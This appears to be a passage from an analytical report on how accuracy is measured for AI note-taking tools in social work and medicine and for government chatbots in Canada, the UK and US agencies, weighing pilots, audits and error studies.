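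The announcement gives neither an error rate nor the time spent checking drafts. It includes a councillor's assurance that a human being will always be involved in the process, but nothing more specific about accuracy. The 65% figure could improve if that person checked drafts less carefully, because they could submit them sooner.

Somerset also repeats Beam's estimate that Magic Notes could save UK social workers 50 million hours and taxpayers more than £1 billion a year. That is about £20 for each hour saved, so the money figure looks like the hours multiplied by a wage. Saving 50 million hours would take about 100,000 social workers, each saving 11 hours a week for 45 weeks a year, the same weekly saving as in Somerset's small pilot.

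techUK (2025) reports similar results from Kent County Council, where 29 practitioners saved an average of seven hours a week in a pilot and more than 1,000 staff now use the tool. In Dumfries and Galloway, the pilot team saved up to nine hours a week on average. Such figures depend at least partly on staff estimates, as the Copilot figures did. Morgan plans a better test after staff have used the tool for a year, by repeating an earlier study of how they spend their time.

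### The Turing evaluation

Beam commissioned a more detailed evaluation from Rob Procter and Stanislav Zhydkov of the Alan Turing Institute, a research body for data science and AI. They analysed usage data and feedback from 91 staff in Swindon, Barnet and Camden between April and September 2024, and interviewed 11 of them. Social Care Today's *AI is allowing social workers to escape from behind the desk* adds that the research drew on metadata from more than 900 recordings. Metadata, such as the length of a recording, can't show whether the summary matched the conversation.

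Users rated the tool 4.26 out of 5 on average, according to Community Care's *AI tool improves direct work in adult social care despite accuracy concerns*. In Swindon, the average time for follow-up case notes fell from four hours to an hour and a half. The conversation for a Care Act assessment, in which the council works out what support an adult needs, shortened from 90 minutes to 35.

The shorter case notes are a clear gain if the notes are just as good. The shorter conversations are harder to interpret, because social workers may have stopped pausing to write things down, or people may have had less time to explain their situation. One reader of the article asked why a 35-minute assessment should count as a benefit.

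Interviewees mentioned misspelt names, repetition and assumptions about people's needs. One said the tool sometimes added details that nobody had discussed, and another said it was "almost making professional judgements". Other users can learn from these comments which errors to look for, but can't estimate how often they occur. Comparing even 100 of the 900 summaries with their recordings would have given a rough error rate.

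### *Scribe and Prejudice*

The Ada Lovelace Institute published its study, *Scribe and Prejudice*, in February 2026. Its researchers carried out 39 interviews covering 17 councils in England and Scotland. Most of the interviewees were social workers who had used the tools, and the rest were managers and technical experts.

Almost all the social workers reported real benefits, but even enthusiasts had come across errors. One found that a draft had "indicated that there was suicidal ideation" when the client had not said anything like that. The social worker removed the claim before it reached the council's system. Other errors did get through, and Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* quotes someone who had seen wrong names and a conversation about a cat left on a child's file.

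The time staff spent checking drafts varied widely. CASCAIDr (2026), a legal advice organisation for adult social care, notes that some spent an hour checking, while others skimmed the draft in minutes and pasted it into the case system. Bruff told the webinar that some people read the draft in two minutes, while others went through it line by line and saved no time.

Councils mostly measured efficiency, using figures such as hours saved, assessments completed and visits per worker. One manager wanted to test whether social workers could make two home visits a day instead of one. Some councils with more resources also brought people who had grown up in care into their evaluations. Others wanted to do this but could not afford it. Managers were under pressure to show a return on the money spent.

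Councils also disagree about where the tools are safe to use. Some ban them from statutory assessments, safeguarding and decisions about a person's mental capacity, while others allow them if the social worker reviews the output. A ban is a reasonable precaution when the error rate is unknown, because it keeps the tool out of the records where a mistake could do the most damage, but it gives up the time savings on some of the longest documents.

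### Why nobody knows the error rate

Interviews can establish that serious errors happen, but not how often. If one social worker finds invented suicidal thoughts in a draft, the tool can invent them, however satisfied its other users are. Interviews can't measure the frequency because people tend to remember shocking mistakes and forget dull ones, and few keep count of their notes.

Small pilots can also miss rare, serious errors. If the tool invents something serious in one note out of every 200, a reviewer would need to check about 600 randomly chosen notes to have a 95% chance of finding at least one case. A pilot with 20 staff could easily end without anyone noticing the problem, and the council could truthfully report that no serious errors had come to light.

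Asking social workers about their own records does not solve this. According to Bruff, no interviewee thought errors were getting through in their own work, but some had seen what looked like AI errors in colleagues' records. The interviewees may have been unusually careful, but their colleagues would probably have said the same about themselves.

The person described in the record is even less likely to discover the error. A child may not see the file until adulthood, and then only after asking for it. By then the recording no longer exists, so the person has only their memory to challenge an official document. Meanwhile, a false statement could influence decisions about their care without anyone telling them it was a factor.

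Worker satisfaction doesn't measure the errors that workers miss, and it may be higher where they miss more. Someone who spends two minutes checking keeps nearly all the time saved and has little reason to complain, while someone who checks every line does extra work and sees more of the tool's faults.

Managers in Dumfries and Galloway also check the records. Morgan wants them to make sure that each one is personal to the child and does not read as if AI wrote it. A manager can spot stilted language, but one who was not at the meeting has no way of recognising a plausible detail that the AI invented.

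In *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* (Meers, Leishman and colleagues, 2026), carers in England were randomly assigned one of three descriptions of a needs assessment. The social worker either took notes by hand, used an AI tool and checked the summary, or used the tool with no mention of a check. Scores fell sharply on nearly every measure when the description did not mention checking. When it did, the AI version scored higher than handwritten notes on transparency and on gathering enough information for a fair decision, but lower on privacy and on treating the person as more than a case. Mentioning a check was enough to raise scores, but in practice that check could be an hour's work or a two-minute skim.

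### The case for the tools

The strongest arguments for these tools concern the quality of conversation as well as speed. Some of Morgan's staff estimated that writing notes by hand took up 30 to 40% of the time in complex meetings. One social worker in the Turing evaluation recalled a manager who spent 90% of supervision sessions looking at a laptop, and said that with the phone recording, they could have a proper conversation.

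The tools also make the job more accessible. A social worker with ADHD, dyslexia and arthritis used to need a couple of days to write some assessments. Talking to Magic Notes for 20 minutes and correcting the draft cut the time by at least half. Other users stopped working at night and at weekends, which matters in a profession that struggles to keep staff.

Handwritten notes have errors too, and councils do not know how many. Morgan said his case notes became shorter and less detailed as he gained experience and had less time. An AI record can preserve a child's exact words, which few people could write down during a visit. Parker accepts that AI notes, used responsibly, may be as good as or better than a stretched social worker's own.

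That could well be true on average, but the two kinds of notes probably contain different errors. A tired social worker is likely to leave things out or misremember them, but much less likely to invent a client's suicidal thoughts. A fair comparison would therefore record the type and severity of errors as well as their number. Clinicians have already tried this with medical notes.

### How clinical studies counted errors

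Memon, Brand and colleagues (2026), in *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, compared AI notes with doctors' own notes at a hospital service on Australia's Gold Coast. The tool ran silently during appointments while doctors wrote their notes as usual, and a senior clinician scored 18 pairs of notes. The AI drafts averaged 4.56 out of 5 for thoroughness, against 3.94 for the doctors' notes. The doctors' notes scored slightly higher for accuracy, at 4.83 against 4.67, a total difference of about three points across the 18 pairs.

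That is encouraging for the AI drafts, which nobody had yet corrected. But the sample was tiny, the scorer was on the project team, and the transcript used for the comparison came from the AI tool, so some misheard words could have gone unnoticed. In a separate survey, 47% of the 43 staff who replied had seen invented or incorrect information in the tool's output. Like the complaints about Gennai, this figure is a share of users rather than an error rate.

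A larger study at the University of California, Davis, measured error rates. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) report on a two-month pilot in 2024, in which 31 doctors reviewed 356 of the 7,545 AI-drafted notes, each checking their own. They rated each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could do if nobody corrected it. They found omissions in 18% of the reviewed notes and invented information in 11.5%. Nineteen notes (5.3%) contained an error that posed a serious risk, such as a wrong dose or a false statement that the patient had diabetes.

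If the other drafts were similar, about 400 of the 7,545 would have contained a serious error before editing. The true number could be higher, since the doctors worked partly from memory and may have missed errors. They were also volunteers, and most reviewed fewer notes than the 20 requested. Entering the ratings was quick, though, taking a median of 38 seconds per note on top of the time needed to read it.

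The Davis team also measured how much doctors edited the drafts. On average, one doctor changed 1.9% of the words and another changed 69.3%. In a subset of 960 notes, 14.9% had no edits. Some of these probably needed none, because the doctors found nothing wrong with about two thirds of the notes they reviewed, but others may have gone unread.

Using actors avoids the problem of memory. In *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025) played recordings of eight acted consultations to seven commercial tools and compared the summaries with human-verified transcripts. All seven tools made errors, and four doctors rated the severity of each error from 1 (not relevant) to 5 (fatal).

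| Type of error | Share of all errors | Share of that type rated 4 or above |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions | 83.8% | 5.3% |
| Factual inaccuracies | 8.3% | 17.6% |
| Inventions | 7.8% | 18.8% |

Inventions were more than three times as likely as omissions to be severe, but omissions were so common that they made up 60% of the severe errors. A social worker who only looks for false statements would miss most of the severe errors, and omissions are difficult to spot because there is no text to check.

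Draper and colleagues also combined the errors into a score that weights severe errors more heavily. An error of severity *w* adds *eʷ − e* points, where *e* is about 2.718. A negligible error (*w* = 2) adds 4.67 points and a fatal one (*w* = 5) adds 146, so one fatal error counts as much as 31 negligible ones. The weights are debatable, but a council could score errors in care records the same way.

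Summaries of an 11-minute consultation were about as long as those of a 5-minute one. If social work tools do the same, the summary of a long family visit could leave out much more detail than that of a short phone call. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of UK general practitioners, 38% of the 141 users said that having several patients or carers in the room led to more errors, and social workers often meet with several people at once.

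A purchaser can also run this kind of test before signing a contract. Ontario's procurement agency gave two simulated recordings to companies that wanted to sell AI note-taking tools to the province's doctors, and medical professionals assessed the results. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) found that 12 of the 20 tools the agency approved had recorded a different drug from the one prescribed, and nine had included fabricated information. Seventeen had missed key details about a patient's mental health in at least one test.

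The agency had collected evidence on accuracy, but accuracy counted for only 20 of the 530 available points, while having a presence in Ontario counted for 159. A company needed 371 points to pass, so it could score zero for accuracy and still be approved.

Councils could copy the methods of these studies, but they should not simply adopt the error rates. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* notes that reported rates of invented content in AI medical summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6%, and social work conversations differ from medical ones. The Davis and Draper studies also tested products from 2024 and early 2025, and newer versions may be better.

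Checking a sample of summaries against their recordings would take a large user relatively little time. If Kent checked 600 summaries at half an hour each, the work would take 300 hours. That is about 4% of the time saved in one week, if 1,000 staff really save seven hours each.

The more serious objection is privacy, because reviewers would be listening to intimate conversations, and people would need to know this when they agreed to be recorded. Councils could avoid the problem by having actors record scripted conversations with regional accents, interpreters and several people talking at once. This would measure only the tool's errors. To find out how many of these social workers miss, a council would have to compare a sample of finished records with the recordings before deleting them.

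## Government chatbots for the public: Canada's tax agency and GOV.UK

Social workers can correct an AI draft before it enters the record, but no official checks a government chatbot's answer before a member of the public reads it. Errors therefore go uncaught unless the person who asked notices them. Accuracy is easier to measure here than in social work, though, because most questions about tax rules or benefits have a right answer that an expert can look up.

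The Canada Revenue Agency (CRA), which collects federal taxes and pays benefits, launched a chatbot called Charlie in 2020 and has mostly reported how much people use it. In the UK, the Government Digital Service (GDS) has been testing GOV.UK Chat since 2023 and has published figures for accuracy as well as usefulness and satisfaction.

### Charlie's seven million conversations

Diane Lebouthillier, then Canada's national revenue minister, announced the tax agency's chatbot, Charlie, in February 2020. It answered general questions on the agency's website but could not access anyone's tax account. CFJC Today's *AI experts say CRA must fix human responses before pursuing AI* (2025) describes it as rule-based, unlike generative AI, which composes new text.

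By December 2025, people had asked Charlie, the Canada Revenue Agency's chatbot, more than 18 million questions in more than 7 million conversations, according to *The CRA spent $18M on 'Charlie,' a new tax information chatbot* (Nardi, 2025). The agency had spent over C$18 million on it since 2018–19, including C$13.67 million on salaries and C$3.21 million on IT consultants. That is about a dollar a question, which is surely much cheaper than a 16-minute phone call with an agent.

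A dollar a question is good value only if the answers are right, and the counts include both right and wrong answers. They also include nearly 180,000 interactions in 2024 that the agency classed as "chit chat". A bad answer can raise the count if the person rephrases the question and tries again.

The documents the agency gave Parliament do mention an "accuracy threshold" of 70% for part of this period. Nardi takes this to mean that Charlie answered 30% of the agency's test questions wrong, though the threshold could instead be a minimum Charlie had to reach. At a 30% error rate, more than five million of Charlie's 18 million answers would have been wrong.

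### Six questions from the Auditor General

In October 2025, Canada's Auditor General, Karen Hogan, published an independent test of the chatbot Charlie in *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres*. Auditors asked Charlie six questions, two each on individual taxes, benefits and business taxes, and it answered two accurately. Other publicly available AI tools, which the auditors did not name, answered five of the six accurately.

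The result was embarrassing for the agency, but six questions are too few to measure accuracy. Even if they were a random sample of what people ask, the 95% confidence interval for two correct answers out of six would run from about 4% to 78%. A chatbot that answers 78% of questions correctly would still get two or fewer right in about one of every 40 six-question tests, and one that answers 4% correctly would get two or more right about as often.

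The result is strong evidence that Charlie was not 90% accurate on questions like these, but only weak evidence against the agency's 70% figure. A chatbot that is right 90% of the time has about a 1 in 800 chance of scoring two or less. The chance is 7% for one that is right 70% of the time, and 34% for one that is right half the time.

The gap between Charlie and the other tools is not statistically significant either. They answered the same questions, so only those that one side got right and the other got wrong help to compare them. In the case most favourable to the other tools, there were three such questions, and the other tools got all three right. If a coin toss had decided each one, the same side would have got all three right 25% of the time, well above the usual 5% cut-off. Treating the two scores as independent samples gives 24%. If the real gap is as wide as the measured one,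 about 20 questions would probably have been enough to confirm it.

Charlie's result also depends on which questions were asked. According to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #10 for Public Accounts in the 45th Parliament*, Hogan told a parliamentary committee that Charlie contained only general information about personal income tax, so it struggled with business questions. The audit does not identify the two questions Charlie got right. If both concerned individual taxes, Charlie may have been reliable on that subject and useless outside it; otherwise, it was failing even at questions it was designed to answer.

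Under either explanation, a business owner could get a wrong answer, but the first calls for more content and the second for better answers. Hogan recommended neither remedy, saying it was up to the agency's managers to decide whether to improve or scrap Charlie. Her audit was about telephone call centres and covered the chatbot in only two paragraphs.

### How often the agents were right

The same auditors made 167 calls to the agency's contact centres between February and May 2025, asking up to five general questions in each. They also reviewed a sample of 153 recorded calls from real taxpayers, some of which concerned the caller's own account. The table shows the percentage of responses they judged accurate in both sets of calls, and the percentage they judged complete in the calls they made themselves.

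| Area | Auditors' calls, accurate | Auditors' calls, complete | Recorded calls, general questions, accurate | Recorded calls, account questions, accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual taxes | 17% | 17% | 50% | 93% |
| Benefits | 56% | 33% | 89% | 98% |
| Business taxes | 54% | 31% | 80% | 71% |

Agents did much better with real callers, partly because real callers also ask easier questions, such as how to contact another part of the agency. But general questions make up only about a fifth of calls, so the recorded sample probably includes around ten of them in each area, which makes the figures for general questions nearly as uncertain as Charlie's score.

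According to openparliament.ca's transcript, Hogan told the committee that Charlie's 33% was better than people could expect if they phoned with general questions. Global News' *CRA says AI will help boost call centre accuracy for taxpayers* (2025) went further, reporting that the audit found the chatbot more likely than an agent to answer accurately. But Charlie's score beats only the agents' 17% for individual taxes. Charlie's test gave equal weight to all three areas, and weighting the agents' results the same way gives (17 + 56 + 54) ÷ 3, or about 42%. An agent with that accuracy would get two or three out of six questions right, so the evidence doesn't show whether Charlie or the agents are more accurate.

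This comparison weakens the argument that the agency should have sent people to a human instead of the chatbot. Many people did not have that option. In 2024–25, the phone system diverted 8.6 million calls to automated services without offering an agent, and callers who chose to speak to an agent waited 31 minutes on average.

It does not make Charlie good enough. An agent can ask about a caller's circumstances, and a bad agent misleads only the callers they speak to. A rule-based chatbot gives the same wrong answer to everyone who asks the same question in the same way. This makes its errors easier to fix once they are found, but someone has to check its answers to find them.

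The experts quoted by CFJC Today thought it was risky for the agency to turn to AI while its own staff struggled to give accurate information. One reason to agree is that an organisation whose staff often give wrong answers may also struggle to notice when its chatbot gives them.

The audit suggests why the human agents did so badly. Accuracy and completeness together made up 9% of an agent's performance score, while call handling time and keeping to the schedule made up 45%. An agent who gave every caller wrong information could still have scored 91% by getting full marks on everything else. The agency also reported that 77% of callers were satisfied, but it had surveyed fewer than 2% of answered calls and nobody who failed to get through.

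### Who marks the answers

The Canada Revenue Agency does check its agents' accuracy, and has reported rates above 87% since 2019. Its *Continuous service improvement at the CRA* gives a rate of 92% for 2025, based on 164,616 evaluations. Accuracy on general questions was 94%.

With that many evaluations, the random error is about a tenth of a percentage point, but a large sample does not correct lenient marking. The auditors re-examined 51 of the agency's earlier evaluations. The agency had rated every business tax call among those 51 accurate and complete, but the auditors judged 90% of these calls accurate and only 50% complete. In one case, an evaluator had passed a call after assessing a single answer, although the agent's other answers were wrong.

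The auditors placed their own calls in 2025, the same year as the agency's 94%, so improvement over time can't explain much of the gap. Harder questions and stricter marking probably each explain part of it. CFJC Today's *It's the first tax season since the CRA revamped its services* (2026) reports that the agency has since "rejigged standards for accuracy", which will make later figures hard to compare with earlier ones. Ministers replied to the audit by stressing improvements on questions about people's own accounts, which make up 80% of calls according to the Canada Revenue Agency's *The Minister of Finance and National Revenue and the Secretary of State* (2025). The audit broadly supports this claim of improvement, except on business taxes.

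### About 90% before release

The agency has replaced the rule-based Charlie with a generative chatbot. Nardi dates the change to November 2025, though the agency was already referring to a generative "beta" in October. The Canada Revenue Agency's *Standing Committee on Public Accounts (PACP)* (2025) says the November upgrade expanded the chatbot's coverage from 6,000 of the agency's web pages to more than 18,000. This should help with questions Charlie had no content to answer.

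In tests before release, the chatbot's accuracy was "approximately 90%". The agency told Parliament that the exact number of correct answers in live use "cannot be precisely determined without conducting a comprehensive review of all interaction transcripts".

That is true of the exact accuracy rate, but a random sample would give a close enough estimate. If experts marked 1,000 randomly chosen answers and found 90% of them right, the true rate would probably be between 88% and 92%, however many millions of questions the chatbot had answered. The agency's evaluators already review more than 100,000 phone calls a year, so marking 1,000 chatbot answers would add less than 1% to the number of items they check.

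Another Canadian government team, the Canada.ca Experience Office (2025), was already having experts mark a sample of AI answers given to real users. The answers came from three public trials of AI Answers, a generative tool that draws on government websites. Several hundred of the questions concerned the tax agency's services.

| Trial | Questions | Accuracy | Positive feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
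| June–July 2025 | 1,763 | 94% | 88% |
| October–November 2025 | 2,866 | 95% | 77% |
| December 2025–January 2026 | 3,222 | 96.7% | 65% |

Accuracy rose slightly while positive feedback fell by 23 percentage points. The last trial covered more complex topics, which may be why people liked it less. A team that had only the feedback would have concluded that the answers were getting worse.

These accuracy figures have flaws. The office gives two incompatible sample sizes for the first trial, 800 questions in one place and 13% of the total, or about 230, in another. In the third trial, an automatic scoring system gave 174 of the 1,155 marks. The definition of accurate also matters, since 95% of answers in the second trial counted as accurate but only 80.5% as fully correct and useful. Even so, the office showed that live accuracy can be measured, and it did so before the tax agency told Parliament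 that measuring it was difficult.

### Why live accuracy can differ

A chatbot's accuracy may differ between testing and public use, most obviously because users may ask different questions from the testers. Suppose a chatbot gets 95% of simple questions right and 70% of complicated ones. If simple questions make up 80% of the test, it scores 90%. If they make up only half of what the public asks, the same chatbot's live accuracy is 82.5%. Live accuracy could also be higher than the test score if testers deliberately choose hard questions.

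Real users are also vaguer than testers, and they ask follow-up questions. The Canada.ca Experience Office found that answers to follow-up questions were 2% more likely to contain errors.

Tax rates, forms and deadlines change, so a chatbot that passed a test in November may give outdated answers in April. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, fact-checkers at the UK charity Full Fact asked several leading consumer chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The answers were often reliable, but some chatbots presented outdated information as current, and a handful of their answers were clearly inconsistent over time. Testers who ask each question only once can't detect this inconsistency.

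The UK Home Office uses a generative tool to summarise asylum cases. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* found higher error rates in spot checks of live summaries than in pilot testing. The department's subject experts had checked only 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July. This tool is very different from a tax chatbot, but its higher error rate after the pilot is a good reason not to assume that a chatbot will stay as accurate as it was in testing.

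The Canada Revenue Agency's *Canadians experience improved service delivery and responsiveness from the CRA* (2026) reports over 445,000 chat sessions between 23 February and 30 April, "allowing users to find their own answers" to more than 657,000 questions. These figures don't measure how many answers were correct. If live accuracy was 90%, about 66,000 answers were wrong, rising to about 131,000 if it was 80%.

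The Canada Revenue Agency publishes no live accuracy rate for its chatbot to compare with the 92% it reports for agents. Its *Update on contact centres for the 2026 tax-filing season* (2026) explains how trained evaluators mark phone calls, then encourages people to use the chatbot and other digital tools to find "reliable answers in minutes". Boileau, the Taxpayers' Ombudsperson, wants the agency to make better use of AI chatbots but leave decisions on tax accounts to people, according to The Canadian Press' *Watchdog says tax code is 'completely nuts' and calls for simplification, automation* (2026). Marking a sample of the chatbot's answers first would show whether sending more people to it is a good idea.

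The US tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service, collects performance data on its chatbots, but a Treasury inspector found the data too unreliable to show whether they work well, according to *Are IRS Chatbots Really Helping Taxpayers?* (Bramwell, 2026).

### GOV.UK Chat's first pilot

The UK's Government Digital Service (GDS) built its first prototype of GOV.UK Chat in July 2023. The system searches the guidance on GOV.UK, the UK government's main website, for passages relevant to a question, and a language model writes an answer from them. With this technique, called retrieval-augmented generation, the search may miss the right page or the model may misstate what the page says.

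The Government Digital Service (GDS) tested its GOV.UK chatbot in three internal rounds and with a dozen people before inviting 1,000 users to try it. *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (GDS, 2024) reports that nearly 70% of the 157 survey respondents found the answers useful and just under 65% were satisfied.

GDS also asked experts to mark a sample of answers, and concluded that the answers were not accurate enough for GOV.UK. In a few cases, the chatbot presented false information as fact. GDS found that some users dismissed the risk of errors because they trusted the GOV.UK name. People may be less inclined to check a government chatbot's answers than those of a company's customer-service bot, so the government chatbot may need to be more accurate.

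GDS decided to work on accuracy and run more tests instead of launching. The government later announced a trial of the chatbot to support small businesses, and ITPro's *UK government trials chatbots in bid to bolster small business support* reported that the chatbot could expand to the whole website if the trial went well.

### From 76% to 90%

Two public pilots followed. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), by the Government Digital Service (GDS), describes them in unusual detail. In the first, 10,136 people asked a web version of the chatbot 23,838 questions. GDS staff scored 1,084 question-and-answer pairs by hand, analysed 576 surveys and watched 99 people attempt timed tasks. In the second, 641 people used the chatbot in the GOV.UK app for four weeks and asked 2,670 questions. GDS reviewed the answers to 1,338 questions that were within the chatbot's scope.

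Accuracy rose from 76% at the earliest benchmark to 90%. GDS attributes this to its data scientists' work and to better underlying models. It changed how the system splits up and ranks web pages, and it added a step that decides whether to answer, ask for clarification or decline. Users' opinions hardly changed over the same period:

| | 2023 pilot | App pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Found it useful | Nearly 70% | 73% |
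| Satisfied | Just under 65% | 64% |
| Survey responses | 157 | 45 |
| Accuracy | 76% (earliest benchmark, date not given) | 90% (latest figure) |

The share of inaccurate answers fell from 24% to 10%, while reported satisfaction stayed the same. The app survey's 73% satisfaction figure represents 33 of 45 responses, with a 95% confidence interval of about 59% to 84%. The surveys could therefore have missed a real improvement in satisfaction, and GDS could not have learned from them that its error rate had more than halved.

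The sample for accuracy was much larger. If the 90% comes from the 1,338 reviewed answers, its margin of error is under two percentage points. The marking is a larger source of uncertainty. The Government Digital Service (GDS) used both subject experts and automated tools, and its *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) explains that one of the automated methods has a language model judge the answers. That model might overlook the same mistakes as the chatbot. GDS has not published how many answers the experts and the tools each marked, or how often they agreed.

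Assessors rate an answer as accurate only if it meets all the standards of published GOV.UK content, and many of the answers they marked inaccurate dealt with only part of the question. The Canadian AI Answers tool's score of 96.7% doesn't show that it is better, because the two teams marked different questions by different rules.

In the pilots, GOV.UK Chat answered 88% of the questions within its scope and declined the rest. If the 90% accuracy applies only to the questions it answered, about 792 of every 1,000 in-scope questions got an accurate answer, 88 got an inaccurate one and 120 got none. Declining more often could raise accuracy while helping fewer people, so the accuracy and answer rates are best read together. Charlie's score of two out of six doesn't separate wrong answers from refusals, although admitting it could not help would have done less harm than giving a wrong deadline.

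### The decision to expand

Newer models made the chatbot's answers better but slower, and GDS accepted an average wait of 10.7 seconds because it considered accuracy most important. Satisfaction rose when GDS simulated faster answers, so a team that aimed only for satisfaction might well have chosen a faster, less accurate model.

In March 2026 GDS said that the pilots had given it enough confidence to open the chatbot to everyone who uses the GOV.UK app. Its reasons included accuracy, usefulness, time savings and safety. All 508 attempts to trick the chatbot into giving an inappropriate or harmful response had failed. GDS's accounts of the pilots give no minimum accuracy for a launch, so it is unclear whether 85% would have been enough. The decision would have been easier to judge if GDS had set a minimum before the test and published it.

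The Government Digital Service (GDS) made the chatbot available in the GOV.UK app without publicity on 26 March and launched it officially on 14 May. By then, more than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions, according to GDS's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). GDS said it was seeing "the same level of performance" as in the pilot, but it did not specify which measures it meant or give a new accuracy figure. People have to opt in to use the chatbot. The app had 563,000 registered users, according to Trendall's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (2026), so about 1.4% of them had tried it.

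GDS is well placed to fill this gap because it already monitors live answers automatically and flags possible problems for human review. It would also need to check a random sample of all answers to estimate an error rate, since flagged answers leave out the mistakes that the monitoring misses. GDS planned to start testing the chatbot later in 2026 on the GOV.UK website, where many more people could use it.

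The published figures do not separate errors by severity or topic either. Demand since March has been strongest for tax, driving and benefits, where an incomplete answer could leave out a condition that decides whether someone qualifies. Partial answers can be serious errors. Omissions accounted for most of the severe errors in Draper and colleagues' tests of AI medical notes.

The UK evidence also lacks a human baseline. GDS says GOV.UK Chat scores higher than widely used consumer assistants on government questions, but does not publish the assistants' scores. In 2024 it said it had not compared the chatbot with ordinary search because its existing metrics were unsuitable. GDS could adapt the Canadian auditors' method by putting the same several hundred questions, rather than six, to the chatbot, departmental helplines and people using the website's search.

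## Staff chatbots in US agencies

Anyone can test a public chatbot by asking it questions, as the Canadian auditors did with Charlie. But chatbots for government staff sit behind a login, so outsiders learn about their errors only if the agency publishes results, staff talk to reporters, or a watchdog with inside access investigates. Staff talked to reporters at the US Food and Drug Administration, and an inspector general investigated at the Department of Veterans Affairs. The Pentagon has by far the most users of the three, but outsiders know little about its chatbots' accuracy beyond what a few users told reporters.

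### Elsa at the Food and Drug Administration

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell in the US. On 2 June 2025 it launched Elsa, a chatbot that helps staff read, write and summarise documents. In its launch announcement, the FDA said it was already using Elsa to speed up reviews of clinical trial plans, shorten scientific evaluations and identify high-priority targets for inspection. The commissioner, Marty Makary, called the pilot "very successful" and said the rollout was "ahead of schedule and under budget". The announcement doesn't include an error rate or figures for the time saved.

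Within two days, some staff said Elsa could give wrong answers, while others found it accurate and helpful, according to Al-Faruque (2025), in *FDA's Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff*. Later that month, agency officials told a conference that they had taken steps to ensure Elsa would not hallucinate (present invented information as fact) like other AI tools, Regulatory Focus reported.

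In July, CNN published interviews with six current and former FDA employees. According to Gizmodo's summary, three had found Elsa helpful for tasks such as meeting notes and three said it made up studies, though the two groups may overlap. One employee said, "Anything that you don't have time to double-check is unreliable," as quoted in Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies*.

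Makary replied that he had not heard those specific concerns and that staff did not have to use Elsa. But drug companies and patients have no say in whether a reviewer uses it. The Decoder's *FDA is using an AI system* reports that the agency's AI chief, Jeremy Walsh, acknowledged the problem and said Elsa was "no different" from many other language models. His acknowledgment is hard to reconcile with what officials had told the conference a month earlier.

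Reports from three employees are enough to show that Elsa can invent studies, but not how often it does. Its mistakes also vary in severity. A reviewer who looks up an invented study will find that it doesn't exist, but has to read a real study to catch a false summary of it. NOTUS's *‘They Have To Figure Out If They Can Trust The Software’* reports that Makary told CNN most staff used Elsa for its "organization abilities", including finding studies, though he had previously said it would revolutionise drug approvals. Even when staff use Elsa only to find studies, an invented source could mislead a reviewer.

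The interviews also cast doubt on the claims about speed. One employee complained of wasting "a lot of extra time" on the vigilance Elsa required, according to Futurism. The launch announcement did not mention time spent checking Elsa's output, so readers could not tell whether the agency had subtracted it from the time savings it claimed.

The FDA said, citing internal data, that more than 70% of its staff were using Elsa voluntarily by December 2025. It did not say how often someone had to use the tool to count as a user. The high uptake might mean that Elsa had improved, or that staff had learned to use it only for meeting notes and other work where a mistake does little damage.

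The agency has since released Elsa 4.0 and begun connecting it to a new platform that combines more than 40 data sources. This may well reduce errors, because employees had complained that Elsa lacked access to relevant documents and could not answer basic questions about a company's past applications. The FDA also says that "human subject matter experts verify all inputs, analytic processes, and output implementation". The law firm Hogan Lovells notes that it is still unclear to what extent Elsa invents citations or misrepresents findings.

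If experts do verify everything, the agency is already doing most of the work needed to measure an error rate and only has to record what they correct. It could also start by measuring only how often citations are invented. Looking up 1,000 randomly chosen citations at two minutes each would take about 33 hours.

### Chat tools for clinicians at Veterans Affairs

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs a national health service for veterans, lets staff use two general-purpose chat tools with patient information: VA GPT, which it built, and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. According to Task & Purpose, VA GPT had nearly 100,000 users in September 2025, and the department estimated that it saved them two to three hours each a week. That would total about 200,000 to 300,000 hours a week.

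A clinician pastes in patient information with an instruction, or prompt, and can copy the output into the patient's health record. The VA Office of Inspector General, the department's independent watchdog, began reviewing this practice in October 2025 and was concerned enough to publish a memorandum before finishing. In *Review of VHA’s Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (15 January 2026), it warned that the health service had no formal mechanism to identify, track or resolve risks from generative AI. The two small teams leading the health service's AI work had not coordinated with the department's National Center for Patient Safety before giving clinicians the tools.

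The VA Office of Inspector General published its final report, *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), in June. The department cannot measure how widely staff use the tools for clinical work, so inspectors looked at an app where staff share prompts. Of its 135 prompts, 79 (59%) were clinical, including 56 for writing notes and 17 for summarising. People who share prompts are probably keener than most users, so the clinical share of all use may differ. The department did not evaluate the prompts, even though wording can affect the number of errors. A flawed prompt that becomes popular could put the same kind of mistake into many patients' records.

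The department's AI leaders told inspectors that the tools were like search engines and that users were responsible for how they used them. The Inspector General rejected the comparison because a search engine finds existing pages, whereas a chat tool composes new text. Users can check a search result by opening the source, but they have to go back through the patient's chart to find out what a summary left out.

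One leader also described guidance to minimise bureaucracy and "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". There is a good argument for this, since central approval of every prompt would be slow and most uses of a chat tool are harmless. The White House budget office's 2025 memorandum on AI supports reducing bureaucracy but requires safeguards proportionate to the risk. The department applies safeguards such as testing and monitoring to a separate AI note-taking tool, which it labels high-impact. It had not applied them to the chat tools, although most of the clinical prompts in the app did a similar job to the note-taking tool.

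### How an AI error goes uncounted

Hospitals use patient-safety reporting systems to learn from mistakes that individual clinicians might see only once. Staff submit a report when a patient is harmed or narrowly escapes harm, and a patient safety manager assigns the report to a category. Analysts can then look for patterns, such as an increase in patient falls or in mix-ups between two drugs. Investigators sometimes carry out a root cause analysis to work out why an event happened.

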